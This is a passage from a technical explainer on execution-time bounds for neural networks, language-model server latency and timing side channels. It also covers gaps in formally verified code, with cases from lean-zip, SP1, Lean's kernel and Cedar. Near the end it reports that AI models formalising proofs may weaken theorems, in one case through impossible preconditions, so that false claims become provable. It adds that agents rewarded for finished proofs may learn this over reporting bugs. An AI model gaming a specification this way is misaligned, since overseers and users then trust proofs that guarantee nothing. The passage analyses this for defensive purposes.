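- Secret-independent duration: the running time doesn't depend on secret data.

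Suppose a program compares a guess with an eight-character password, needs 10 cycles per character and stops at the first mismatch. Its duration is bounded at 80 cycles. But a guess that first goes wrong at the first character takes 10 cycles and one that first goes wrong at the fourth takes 40, so an attacker can work out the password one character at a time. If the program always compares all eight characters, it takes 80 cycles every time, so its duration is bounded, constant and independent of the password. If it also adds a random wait of up to 20 cycles, its duration is no longer constant, but it still does not depend on the password and never exceeds 100 cycles.

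A car's controller mainly needs a bound. An early answer does no harm, but a late one might.

### From a program to a number of cycles

Static analysis computes a worst-case execution time (WCET) without running the program. Brandner (2025), in *Critical Embedded Real-Time Systems*, a course at Télécom Paris, covers the usual parts of the method: loop bounds, pipeline and cache analysis, and a search for the longest path. For `layer` with the 2-by-3 matrix, the analysis goes like this:

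1. The tool reads the compiled program and builds a control-flow graph. Each node is a block of instructions that always run together, and each arrow leads to a block that can run next. To keep the example simple, let `layer` have only two blocks, one that runs once per row and one that runs once per multiplication.
2. The tool finds a limit for each loop, or the programmer supplies one. Here the outer loop makes two passes, and the inner loop makes three passes per row.
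3. A model of the processor gives the longest time each block can take. It has to include the pipeline, in which the processor starts an instruction before earlier ones have finished, and the cache, a small fast memory for recently used data. Suppose the row block takes 20 cycles and the multiplication block takes 12 when all the data is in the cache.
4. The tool looks for the path with the largest total. TUHH's *Overview on Static Timing Analysis* describes how: multiply each block's time by the number of times it can run, and maximise the sum with integer linear programming.

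The last step is to maximise the running time, 20r + 12p cycles, where the row block runs r times (at most 2) and the multiplication block runs p times (at most 3r). The maximum is 20·2 + 12·6 = 112 cycles, when r = 2 and p = 6.

Unlike symbolic execution, counting how often each block runs doesn't require listing the paths one by one. The comparison `s > 0` adds only one variable per branch to the solver's problem, however many rows there are.

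The same calculation gives a bound of M·(20 + 12N) cycles for any size up to M rows and N columns, or about 201 million cycles for 4,096 by 4,096. Without limits on m and n, there is no bound, so a server that reads them from a model file has to check that they are within the limits first.

The bound depends heavily on the cache. If every multiplication may have to fetch a weight from main memory, which takes 50 more cycles, the bound rises to 2·(20 + 3·62) = 412 cycles. A good cache analysis can lower it. Processors load memory in lines of, say, 64 bytes, and the six weights take up only 24 bytes. If the tool can show that the weights share one line, that everything else is already in the cache and that nothing pushes the line out, only the first multiplication can miss, and the bound is 162 cycles.

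On some processors, when the tool can't determine whether a memory access will hit the cache, it can't safely assume a miss. A hit can make the whole program slower, because an instruction that finishes early may change the order in which later ones use a shared part of the processor. Because of this effect, called a timing anomaly, the tool must follow both cases. In their survey *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues name caches, pipelines, branch prediction and other speculation as the features that make bounds hard to compute.

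### Why the longest measured run is not a bound

If a tester calls `layer` a million times in a row, the weights stay in the cache and nearly every run takes at most 112 cycles. In a car, other programs run between calls and may push the weights out of the cache, and then `layer` can take up to 412 cycles. Adding a 20% safety margin to the measured 112 would give 134, which is far too low.

Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, measured how much running times can vary. They ran each of several small networks on a Raspberry Pi a million times with TensorFlow Lite, a popular program for running networks on phones and small devices, and another million times as plain C code from their own tool, Keras2C.

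| Network | Software | Average | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 connections | TensorFlow Lite | 0.027 ms | 15.10 ms |
| 9 connections | Keras2C | 0.0023 ms | 0.06 ms |
| 24,320 connections | TensorFlow Lite | 0.096 ms | 2.269 ms |
| 24,320 connections | Keras2C | 0.98 ms | 1.401 ms |

With TensorFlow Lite, the longest run of the tiny network took more than six times as long as that of the network with 2,700 times as many connections. The delay must therefore come from whatever else the software and the operating system were doing, not from the network's arithmetic, and another million runs might well produce a longer one. None of these numbers is a bound, although Pearce and colleagues label the last column "WCET".

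### Neural networks on a predictable processor

Neural networks themselves are well suited to timing analysis. The function `layer` multiplies m·n pairs of numbers, whatever their values. Once engineers have chosen a network, its sizes are fixed, so every loop has a constant limit, and the only branch that depends on data is the one in max(0, ·). This applies to any feed-forward network, in which data passes through the layers once without looping back.

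The usual software is much harder to analyse. TensorFlow Lite interprets a description of the network, frees memory in the background and needs an operating system. Keras2C takes a network trained in Keras, a Python library, and writes C code that runs only that network and needs no operating system. Pearce and colleagues compiled this code for Patmos, a research processor designed for timing analysis. For example, it has a separate cache that holds whole functions, which makes it easier to predict when the processor has to wait for instructions.

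The main example was a network that steers a model racing car and has to produce an output every 100 ms, in which time the car travels 24 cm at top speed. For the Patmos processor at 50 MHz, the analysis gave an upper bound of 82.83 ms, or about 170 cycles per connection, so the network always meets its deadline.

That result is for a version using fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as integers with an implied scale. With ordinary floating-point numbers, the bound was 3,235 ms, which Pearce and colleagues attribute to how hard it is to predict the time floating-point calculations take. For LeNet-5, the digit-recognition network, the bounds were 0.75 seconds with fixed-point numbers and 30 seconds with floating-point. Fixed-point numbers round differently from those used in training, so the timing proof applies to a slightly different function from the one the engineers trained.

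*Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device* (Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a much larger network, with about 3 million parameters, that removes noise from speech. The bound was 64.4 million cycles, 2.25 times the measured 28.6 million. Much of the gap probably comes from the cache. The tool could not determine the addresses of the data accesses, so it counted no hits and assumed 1.7 million misses, which account for 57% of the bound. Similarly, the assumed misses in `layer` account for most of the 412 cycles.

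Cerioli and colleagues conclude that the network meets its deadline, but their numbers make this doubtful for live sound. At 80 MHz, the bound is 0.8 seconds and the measured time is 0.36 seconds, apparently for a single frame of audio. The network's input has 257 frequencies, which normally come from 512 sound samples, and successive frames overlap by half. At 16,000 samples per second, a common rate for speech, a new frame would arrive every 16 ms, so the 0.8-second bound would be too long to be useful even if it is valid.

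### ACETONE and what it means to preserve a network

ACETONE is a code generator for aviation, where standards require timing bounds. In *ACETONE*, De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022) describe how it turns a trained feed-forward network into C code whose worst-case execution time (WCET) the analysis tool OTAWA can compute. They also state that the code computes the same function as the trained model.

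The evidence for this is differential testing. The code repository for ACETONE, a tool developed by the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, contains scripts that run the C code and Keras on 1,000 test inputs and compare the outputs. De Albuquerque Silva's *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems* gives early results for six networks. The largest difference between outputs was zero for three of them and 0.0046 for one of two aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The timing bounds ranged from 29 million to 109 billion cycles.

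*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) defines more precisely what the C code has to preserve. The program on the aircraft has to meet the same accuracy requirements that the trained model met on test data. In one example, a network that estimates the loads on a helicopter has an average error of 0.033, and the requirement is at most 0.06. The C program's outputs may therefore differ from the trained model's by up to about 0.026 without breaking this requirement. The strictest requirement allowed a difference of 0.015.

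ACETONE's code stayed well within that limit, with a largest difference of 0.0000007 on 2,000 samples. In the terms used for rounding, this is bounded equivalence, but Valot and colleagues only tested it and leave a proof for all inputs to future work. Engineers using ACETONE therefore get a computed bound on running time but only test results for the output.

### Several cores

One processor core is often too slow. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) divide a network's layers among several cores and fix the schedule before the program runs. A core that depends on another's result waits in a loop until the other core sets a flag.

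A loop in which one core waits for another has no fixed limit of its own, so the analysis has to use the schedule. If cores A and B start together and take at most 30 and 50 cycles, and a final 10-cycle step needs both results, the total is at most 50 + 10 = 60 cycles. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues calculated a bound in this way for an image-recognition network on four cores.

| Cycles, in billions | One core | Four cores | Saving |
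|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, computed bound | 29.0 | 26.8 | 8% |
| Whole network, measured | 2.42 | 2.22 | 8% |
| Parallel part, computed bound | 4.81 | 2.60 | 46% |
| Parallel part, measured | 0.27 | 0.19 | 31% |

The whole network gained little because two large layers at the beginning, which take up most of the running time, were not divided. The bounds are more than ten times the measured times, but this doesn't show how pessimistic the analysis is, because the bounds and measurements are for different processors. OTAWA had no model of the processor Aït-Aïssa and colleagues used for their measurements, so they computed the bounds for a simpler chip.

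The bigger problem is that cores sharing a memory slow each other down. In measurements by Aït-Aïssa and colleagues, the step that reads the input took 3.4 times as long when four cores did it at once. They account for this slowdown only by adding a margin to every bound, and unless someone proves that the margin is large enough, the result is an estimate. Even on a single core, one layer unexpectedly took about twice as long in one run out of ten as in the others.

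### Hardware that follows a timetable

One way to prevent interference is to give each core fixed time slots for using the memory. With four cores, each can use only a quarter of the memory bandwidth, even when the others are idle.

*MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) presents a chip design that avoids this. Each core computes only on data in its own small memory, which no other core can use. A separate management core moves data between these memories and the large main memory, following a timetable that engineers work out in advance. *Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (2024) describes the earlier concept and includes compiler tools that compute such a timetable.

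Because the cores share nothing and the design has no timing anomalies, engineers can bound each core's running time separately and combine the results. Only the main memory's response time still varies, so the schedule has to allow for the slowest response every time.

Kirschner and colleagues multiplied two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices 100 times on each version of the chip. The best version, with eight cores, took a median of 729 million cycles, or 4.3 seconds, and the times varied very little. However, they only measured this variation and didn't compute a bound. They also wrote the program by hand, because the chip did not yet have a compiler for whole networks. The multiplication was slow partly because the design trades speed for predictability, and partly because the chip runs on reprogrammable hardware, which has a low clock speed.

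A fixed timetable requires data to move in the same way for every input, as it does in ordinary image-recognition networks. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, the input determines which experts run, so the timetable would have to reserve time for the worst case.

Some networks are so small that timing is hardly a concern. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) describes robot controllers that run on a 128 MHz microcontroller. Their average running times ranged from 10 to 259 microseconds, and even the slowest used less than 3% of the time available. These are averages, not bounds, but a run would have to take more than 30 times as long as usual to miss its deadline. A bound should also be easier to prove for these controllers than for any of the larger systems.

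### Why GPUs defeat the analysis

A WCET tool needs a model of the hardware, and NVIDIA doesn't publish enough detail about its GPUs to build one. Researchers have had to work out from experiments how a GPU schedules threads. Thousands of threads also share the same caches and memory, so the time one access takes depends on what the other threads are doing.

Other programs can also make a network's running time harder to bound. *RTGPU* (2025) notes that the system can't interrupt a copy between the processor's memory and the GPU's once it has begun. If another program has just started a 10 ms copy, a braking network that normally needs 2 ms may take 12 ms. Running several GPU kernels at once also makes their running times less predictable.

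Analysis can bound some of the waiting. NVIDIA's driver lets programs take turns on the GPU, and *GCAPS* (2024) tentatively claims to give the first formal analysis of the longest response time under this default scheme. For example, if three other programs each get turns of 2 ms, a program waits up to 6 ms before each of its own turns. But bounding the total time also requires knowing how long the program's own GPU kernels can take, and in practice that number comes from measurements.

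NVIDIA has tried to remove another source of delay, the CPU that starts each piece of GPU work. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, note that the calls that start GPU work have no timing guarantees. They ran an image-recognition network 50,000 times while other programs kept the computer busy. The median time was 0.83 ms, but the slowest run took 98 ms longer than the fastest, even though the program that started the network had a CPU core to itself.

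One solution is to start a loop on the GPU once and leave it running. The GPU itself checks for new camera images, runs the network and sends out the result. Under the same conditions, the difference between the fastest and slowest runs was at most 0.086 ms for all five networks tested. In a camera system, the longest delay between an event and its appearance on the screen fell from 18.8 to 13.4 ms.

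These are still measurements. When Sinha and colleagues ran five such loops at once, each on its own part of the GPU, the slowest runs took longer than with one loop because the loops still shared caches and memory. The fixed loop would make a timing proof easier, but the proof would still need a model of the GPU.

A car or robot does not need a proven bound on the GPU's running time if it has a safe fallback. A small program on a predictable processor can wait for the network's answer and brake if none arrives within 100 ms. Engineers then have to prove a bound only for the small program. But if the network is often late, the car will often brake unnecessarily.

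### Answers of unknown length

A language model's running time is also hard to bound because the model runs once for every token it produces, and the number of tokens isn't known in advance. In measurements from *ADTGuard* (2026), a model took about 19 ms per token after the first. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, an answer of 512 tokens took 9.6 seconds and one of 1,024 tokens took 19.3 seconds.

A cap on the number of tokens, combined with a proven time limit per token, bounds the time needed to generate an answer. If the server stops after 500 tokens and each token provably takes at most 30 ms, generating the answer takes at most 500 × 30 ms = 15 seconds. This holds for any weights and any prompt, even if the model would never have produced an end marker.

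The cap leaves several things unproved:

- The 30 ms itself. It has to hold for the largest batch and the longest text the server accepts, and on a GPU nobody can currently prove such a number. Extra steps count too. The safety check that *ADTGuard* proposes, for example, adds about 2.3 ms per token.
- The time to read the prompt. In the same measurements, the first token took 25 ms to appear for a prompt of 128 tokens and 203 ms for one of 2,048.
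- The time a request spends in the queue before the server starts on it.
- Whether the answer is complete. A model that reasons at length may reach the cap before it gets to its conclusion.

Waiting is often the largest part of a request's total time. A server can return the same bits every time and still take very different amounts of time to do so. *LLM-42* reports that SGLang's deterministic mode took a median of 10.6 seconds per request when 18 requests arrived per second, and that one request in a hundred took more than 71 seconds. In the standard mode, the figures were 2.8 and 17.4 seconds.

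*Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) proves that if the expected workload exceeds the capacity of the KV cache, waiting times grow without limit under any scheduling method. It also presents a method that keeps the queue from growing indefinitely when the load meets a certain condition. This is a weaker guarantee than a deadline for every request.

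To guarantee a deadline, a server has to turn some requests away. Suppose it processes eight requests at a time, lets eight more wait and refuses the rest. All eight running requests finish within 15 seconds, so every waiting request starts within 15 seconds and finishes within 30, not counting the time for reading prompts. This bound again depends on the figure of 30 ms per token. It also fails if the server pauses a request partway through, as vLLM can do when the KV cache is full.

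Operators can also shorten answers. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) studies how many tokens a model should spend on reasoning for each type of task. More reasoning usually makes answers more accurate, with diminishing returns, but makes other users wait longer. Such a method improves typical waiting times but gives no guarantee for an individual request.

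### Timing that reveals secrets

A bound on running time doesn't prevent a program's timing from revealing a secret. To prove that the timing doesn't depend on the secret, one shows that any two runs with the same public data but different secrets take the same branches and access the same addresses. Cryptographers have long written code with this property.

In `layer`, let the sizes be public and the input x secret. The address i·n + j depends only on the sizes, so two runs with different x access the same memory. The branch on `s > 0` depends on x, but a compiler can replace it with a single instruction that picks the larger of two numbers. The proof must then assume that each instruction takes the same time for all numbers. Some processors violate this assumption by taking longer on numbers extremely close to zero.

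Optimisations can make the running time leak information about the input. Many values in a network are exactly zero, because max(0, ·) produces them, and a programmer could save time by skipping multiplications by zero. The bound for the example would still be about 112 cycles, plus the time needed to check for zeros. But each skipped multiplication would save up to 12 cycles, so anyone who measured the running time could estimate how many zeros the input contains.

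In language-model servers, the main concern is the KV cache. When a server reuses the cached vectors of an earlier prompt that began the same way, the first token arrives sooner. *ADTGuard* reports that reading 2,048 tokens took about eight times as long as reading 128, so users can measure the time saved over a network when the server reuses most of a long prompt. If the server shares its cache among customers, an unusually fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

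Vosti's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers the logits and not the time. The simplest remedy is to give each customer a separate cache, but then the server has to process the same text again for each customer who uses it.

Another remedy is to hold back every first token until a fixed time has passed, for example 250 ms. An outside observer then cannot use timing to tell cached prompts from uncached ones, but every user waits as long as the slowest case. This works only if every first token is ready within 250 ms, because a later one reveals that its prompt was not in the cache.

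## What can still go wrong in code that has been proved correct?

Every proof depends on assumptions. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from certain definitions and conditions. The program can still fail if the fault is in a part the proof doesn't cover, if the theorem is weaker than it looks, if a case occurs that its conditions exclude, or if the machine or the proof checker is faulty.

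### Two bugs around a verified library

By April 2026, ten AI agents had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved theorems about the result, lean-zip. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under 1 GB and then decompressing it returns the original. In a version that Lean presented in June, the caller can choose the size limit.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The post's author removed all theorems and documentation so that the AI agent attacking the code would not learn that it was verified and give up early. In about 19 hours, the agent ran 105.8 million fuzz tests and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It found two bugs outside the proofs, and a 156-byte ZIP file can trigger either one.

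One bug is in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which takes the size of the compressed data from the file's header and requests that much memory without checking it against the file's real length. If the size in the header is several exabytes, the program crashes. The standard tool unzip does make this check. Nobody had stated a theorem about the archive reader, and the round-trip theorem doesn't rule out the bug because it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed.

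The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates n + 24. If the header declares 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then copies in as many as the file supplies. This is the same mistake as in `load`, but underneath a verified program. Proofs about Lean programs assume that the runtime is correct, so no theorem about lean-zip could have excluded it. (TorchLean's CUDA functions, which its proofs don't cover, carry a similar risk.)

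Lean's developers fixed the runtime on 14 April. According to Lean's release notes (2026), it now checks the arithmetic whenever it allocates memory and reports an out-of-memory error if the size is too large. Such a file can no longer corrupt memory, though it may still stop a program that doesn't handle the error.

### A theorem that allows the wrong answer

Suppose someone proves a theorem about `layer` and names it `layer_correct`. Let sᵢ stand for bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ. The theorem guarantees two things for every row i:

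- yᵢ ≥ 0
- yᵢ is either 0 or sᵢ

Both conditions are true of max(0, sᵢ), so the proof succeeds. In the running example, s = [6, −1], and the correct output [6, 0] meets both conditions, but so does [0, 0]. A function that always fills y with zeros would satisfy the theorem for every input, and the car's scores for braking and driving on would always be tied. Adding the condition yᵢ ≥ sᵢ excludes [0, 0], because 0 is less than 6. The three conditions together allow only max(0, sᵢ).

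An easy way to find such gaps is to try to prove the theorem for a deliberately wrong program, like the one that returns zeros. If that proof succeeds, the theorem is too weak.

Specifications can also be plainly wrong. SP1 Hypercube is a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly on a RISC-V processor. In October 2025, its maker Succinct and the company Nethermind announced that they had verified 62 of its instructions in Lean. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, went through the theorems and found complete, correct proofs for 51. The other 11 had various problems:

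| Problem | Instructions |
|---|---|
| No theorem | LUI, AUIPC, LD |
| Unfinished proof | LB, LBU |
| Unfinished proof and wrong specification | LH, LHU, LW, LWU |
| Contradictory preconditions | SLTI |
| Precondition that excludes valid inputs | JALR |

The four wrongly specified instructions load two or four bytes from memory, but their specification describes loading one. If the memory holds the bytes 52 and 18, a two-byte load should give 52 + 18 × 256 = 4,660, while a one-byte load gives 52. Finishing the proofs would probably have exposed the mistake, because a circuit that loads two bytes doesn't match a specification for loading one.

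### Preconditions that nothing can meet

SP1's theorem about SLTI, an instruction that compares a register with a constant, had two contradictory preconditions because of a copy-and-paste error. One required a certain number to be 0, and the other required it to be 1. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the theorem even though it covers no run of any program. Such a proof is called vacuous. The circuit itself was right, and Gunton reports that the corrected theorem was easy to prove.

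The same thing could happen with `layer`. Its specification requires that y doesn't overlap x. If someone copied in the condition that x and y are the same array from a memory-saving version, no call could meet both conditions. A verifier would then accept any postcondition, even y = [7, 7].

One valid run is enough to show that the preconditions don't contradict each other. For `layer`, one can take the arrays from the running example, put them at separate addresses, check that they meet every precondition and run the function. Koska and colleagues' finished runs for their GPU theorems serve the same purpose.

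Preconditions that allow one valid run can still exclude cases that matter. SP1's handling of the JALR instruction is an example. JALR adds two numbers, sets the last binary digit of the sum to 0, and jumps to the resulting address. SP1 didn't clear that digit, so for 1,000 and 5 it computed 1,005 instead of 1,004. This failed a check that addresses are divisible by 4, and SP1's prover crashed.

The theorem about JALR assumed that the sum was already divisible by 4, so it covered most jumps but not the ones that trigger the bug. RISC-V's standard test suite exposed the bug, and Succinct has since fixed it. Gunton notes that compilers almost never produce such jumps, but that an attacker might use one to disrupt the service. The verification project aimed only to show that SP1 accepts no incorrect run, not that it can handle every correct one.

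### When the machine differs from its model

A proof about a GPU kernel assumes that the GPU matches the proof's model of it, and the documentation behind that model can be unclear. Betts and colleagues give an example of nested loops that looked valid under NVIDIA's rules for barriers but left different results in memory on chips from four manufacturers.

The translation from PTX to machine code can also change a result. Unless the PTX code specifies a rounding mode, NVIDIA's final compiler may merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds only once. For example, if a = 1 + 2⁻¹² in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the product a·a rounds to 1 + 2⁻¹¹, so subtracting 1 + 2⁻¹¹ gives 0. The merged operation doesn't round the product before subtracting, so it gives 2⁻²⁴. A proof about the bits of the output that assumes two separate roundings doesn't hold for the merged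 version.

Hardware can also fail. In the running example, `layer` writes a score of 6 for braking and 0 for driving on. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign. If a fault flips that bit in the braking score after `layer` has finished, the score becomes −6 and the car drives on. The proofs about `layer` are still valid, because they assume that memory returns whatever the program last wrote to it. Error-correcting memory repairs most faults of this kind. A fault in the processor's arithmetic may go unnoticed unless the system repeats the calculation on other hardware and compares the results.

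A similar gap can exist between a Lean program and its compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that cuts a piece out of a string. When the requested piece starts at an extremely large position, the function's definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Researchers at Trail of Bits used the definition to prove that the piece was empty and the compiled code to prove that it wasn't. This contradiction let them derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

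The trick requires native evaluation, a feature that runs compiled code and accepts the result as an axiom. Ordinary proofs don't use it. But a deployed Lean program runs as compiled code, so a theorem about this function could be valid while the program returned the wrong string. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch five days after the report.

### Errors in the proof checker

Lean's proof-checking kernel has also had bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, produced with the help of AI. The kernel accepted this invalid proof. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, de Moura, attributes this to a missing check in the kernel, not to a flaw in Lean's logic. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report.

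People who need extra assurance can run a proof through nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the false Collatz proof, because of a different bug. The proof contained an invalid expression in a place that the official kernel didn't inspect. Nanoda inspected that place, but the week-old version lacked the check that would have rejected the expression. The latest version had already fixed this and would have rejected the proof.

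Lean's release notes for September (2026) describe three further ways to prove a false statement, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found using the company's internal models. One involves another number that wraps around, the runtime's 32-bit count of the references to each object. Forcing the count past its limit could make the kernel use memory it had already freed. Nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of the other two bugs.

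All of these bugs require a deliberately constructed input, so a developer is unlikely to trigger one by accident. They matter more for AI-written proofs, because an agent that tries anything the checker might accept could find such a bug without anyone intending it. Lean's guide to validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

### Checking the proof and reading the theorem

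Lean's guide recommends several checks, each stricter than the one before:

- Listing the axioms shows everything that a theorem assumes without proof, including unfinished steps and native evaluation. This exposes both the short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and SP1's unfinished proofs.
- Replaying the stored proof through the kernel catches code that bypassed the kernel the first time.
- With a tool called comparator, a person writes the theorem in a separate file. Comparator builds the proof in isolation and checks that it proves exactly that theorem.

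Comparator would not have stopped the Collatz proof, because it relied on the official kernel. Lean (2026) therefore advises people who might receive malicious proofs to update both the kernel and nanoda.

None of these checks can establish that the theorem means what readers think it means. Sonny demonstrates this in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* with six short Lean files that all build successfully.

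| Misleading result | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 5, with this as an axiom | List of axioms |
| 2 + 2 = 5, with an unfinished proof | List of axioms |
| 2 + 2 = 5, with the kernel's check switched off | Replaying the proof |
| 2 + 2 = 5, in a number system that contains only 0 | Reading the theorem |
| 2 + 2 = 5, with a "+" that adds one too many | Reading the definitions |
| 1 is prime, under a faulty definition | Reading the definitions |

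The last three files also passed nanoda. Their proofs are valid, so a better proof checker would not help.

AI can help with the reading. After the JALR bug, Alex Hicks had an agent list every theorem in the SP1 project with its assumptions and judge whether they were reasonable given the RISC-V standard. The agent found the contradictory preconditions for SLTI and the wrong load sizes. But Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written specifications for Rust programs in which AI judges overlooked a quarter of the faulty ones.

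### Proving facts about the binary

Proving theorems about the binary avoids the need to trust the compiler. The seL4 project completed its first such proof in 2013, according to *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025), and Anthropic and Theorem used the same method for their RISC-V libraries. Zellic's x86 project, a collaboration with a group called V12, published its first theorem on 30 October 2026.

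Leip gives two further reasons for working on the binary. A model of the processor is simpler than a full definition of a source language, so people have less to trust. The proof also covers code that has no high-level source, such as glibc's hand-written assembly.

The remaining assumptions are very specific. The theorem requires the processor in Zellic's test machine, default glibc settings, and no outside interference with the program's memory. It also requires that the vDSO, a small block of code that Linux adds to running programs, be either absent or the exact version on the test machine. Running the program on another server could break several of these assumptions at once.

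Proving properties of the binary is hardly possible for GPU kernels today, because NVIDIA documents PTX in detail but not the machine code that the GPU executes. A proof about a binary also does not correct a wrong specification.

### Testing production code against a proved model

Another option is to prove theorems about a simple model and then test whether the production code behaves the same way. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this for Cedar, a language for access rules. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. Companies can now also use Cedar to restrict AI agents, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway intercepts each request from an agent to use a tool and checks it against the rules.

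Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *How We Built Cedar*. They modelled Cedar in 1,673 lines of Lean and proved, for example, that a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule and that the order of the rules makes no difference. The production code runs to 15,693 lines of Rust, partly because it includes optimisations, error messages and parsers that the model leaves out. Every day, a test system runs both versions on millions of generated inputs and compares the answers.

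They could have deployed the Lean version and avoided the comparison. One reason they didn't was that Lean compiles to C, which is not memory-safe, so an error in Lean's compiler could create a security hole. The overflow in Lean's runtime two years later showed that this kind of risk was real.

Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and testing exposed 21 more. In one case, the model and the Rust code measured string length differently. For example, é can count as one character or two bytes. AWS dropped the feature before release because it confused more people than it helped.

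Testing also missed at least nine bugs. One was in the Rust code for the operator `in`, which checks relationships such as whether a user belongs to a group. A mistake there could give someone the wrong permissions, but the test system never generated an input that triggered it. Another bug made the component that checks rules for errors run forever on certain inputs. These inputs were too rare for testing to find, but the proofs exposed the bug because Lean requires evidence that every recursive function finishes.

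The formal model of Cedar is useful only while it matches the current code, so AWS doesn't release a new version until the model, proofs and tests are up to date, according to Lean's article on Cedar. The rules written in Cedar can still be wrong. AWS lets customers describe a rule for their agents in ordinary language and automatically converts it to Cedar, but the proofs about Cedar's engine don't show that the converted rule matches the description.

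### When AI writes the specification too

AI systems can now write the formal model and the specification as well as the proof, and people disagree about what the results are worth. In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, posted about an experiment in which the AI model Opus 5.5, given a couple of short prompts, formalised the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building AI agents, in Lean and sometimes in the specification language TLA+. This led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions.

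Some readers took the post as evidence that verification now needs only a prompt. Others replied that nobody knew what these proofs verified. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, consider the critics half right, but they accept that the bugs are real and call the result good news. Formalising code requires a person or an AI model to reason explicitly about its behaviour and assumptions, which exposes mistakes even if nobody finishes a proof. The formal model can also serve as a reference for later tests.

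Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude wrote Lean proofs for theorems from one of the company's papers, and that the work exposed an error in 30 pages of mathematics. Succinct had claimed that a protocol reveals nothing about a secret, but it can reveal a tiny amount. The error made no difference in practice. People at Succinct compared each Lean theorem with the English original, and they found it harder to write the definitions that everything else relies on than to get the proofs.

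Critics worry that an AI system may prove something about the wrong program. Researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of Etcd, a database that uses an algorithm called Raft to keep its copies on several machines in agreement. Claude returned more or less the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Such specifications from leading AI models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

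An AI system can also change the theorem. In a test that Tolmach and Klaus take from Cornish and colleagues' FaithformBench, a model had to formalise the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the precondition is impossible and the false step becomes provable. In another study, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original. If training rewards an agent for completing proofs, it may learn to weaken the theorem instead of reporting a bug.

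A bug report requires much less trust than a claim that code is correct, because anyone can confirm the bug by running the real program, even if the formal model that led to it was inaccurate. Cherny's fixes are useful whether or not the model was accurate, but they don't show that the remaining code is free of bugs. Showing that would require a person to review the specification, and a more reliable link between the model and the program than an AI system's reading of the code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend a fixed translator, because correcting one of its rules corrects every translation that uses the rule. Differential testing of the model against the program takes less work but gives weaker evidence that they match.

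### A checklist for claims that software is "verified"

- What exactly is the theorem? Read the statement and the definitions it uses, not only its name.
- Which parts of the running program does it leave out?
- Would a useless program satisfy it, such as one that always returns zero?
- Can someone show a run that meets all the preconditions? Do real inputs always meet them?
- Is the theorem about the binary, the source code or a separate model? If it is about a model, is the link to the real code a proof, a fixed translator, tests or an AI system's interpretation?
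- Which input sizes, processor, number of threads and kind of arithmetic does it assume?
- Which axioms does the proof use, and which versions of which checkers have accepted it?
- Who reviewed the specification, and did the same AI system write both the specification and the proof?
- Can outsiders rebuild the proof from named versions of the code and the specification?

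## What do these proofs contribute to the safety and security of an AI system?

Proofs about the code around a neural network could rule out some kinds of attack, ensure that test results for a model also apply to the deployed program, and provide evidence for certification. Researchers disagree about whether proofs could also show that an AI system does no harm.

### Closing routes of attack

Model servers accept files and prompts from strangers, who may look for inputs that the programmers didn't expect. The table lists ten vulnerabilities that became public between January 2024 and August 2026, each with the property whose proof would have ruled it out.

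| Software | Date | Fault | Property that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | May 2026 | The model loader reads past the end of a buffer | Memory safety |
| llama.cpp | March 2026 | The size of a tensor wraps to a small number | Memory safety |
| llama.cpp | March 2026 | A size wraps while the program reads the file header | Memory safety |
| llama.cpp | August 2026 | Restoring a saved KV cache writes past a buffer | Memory safety |
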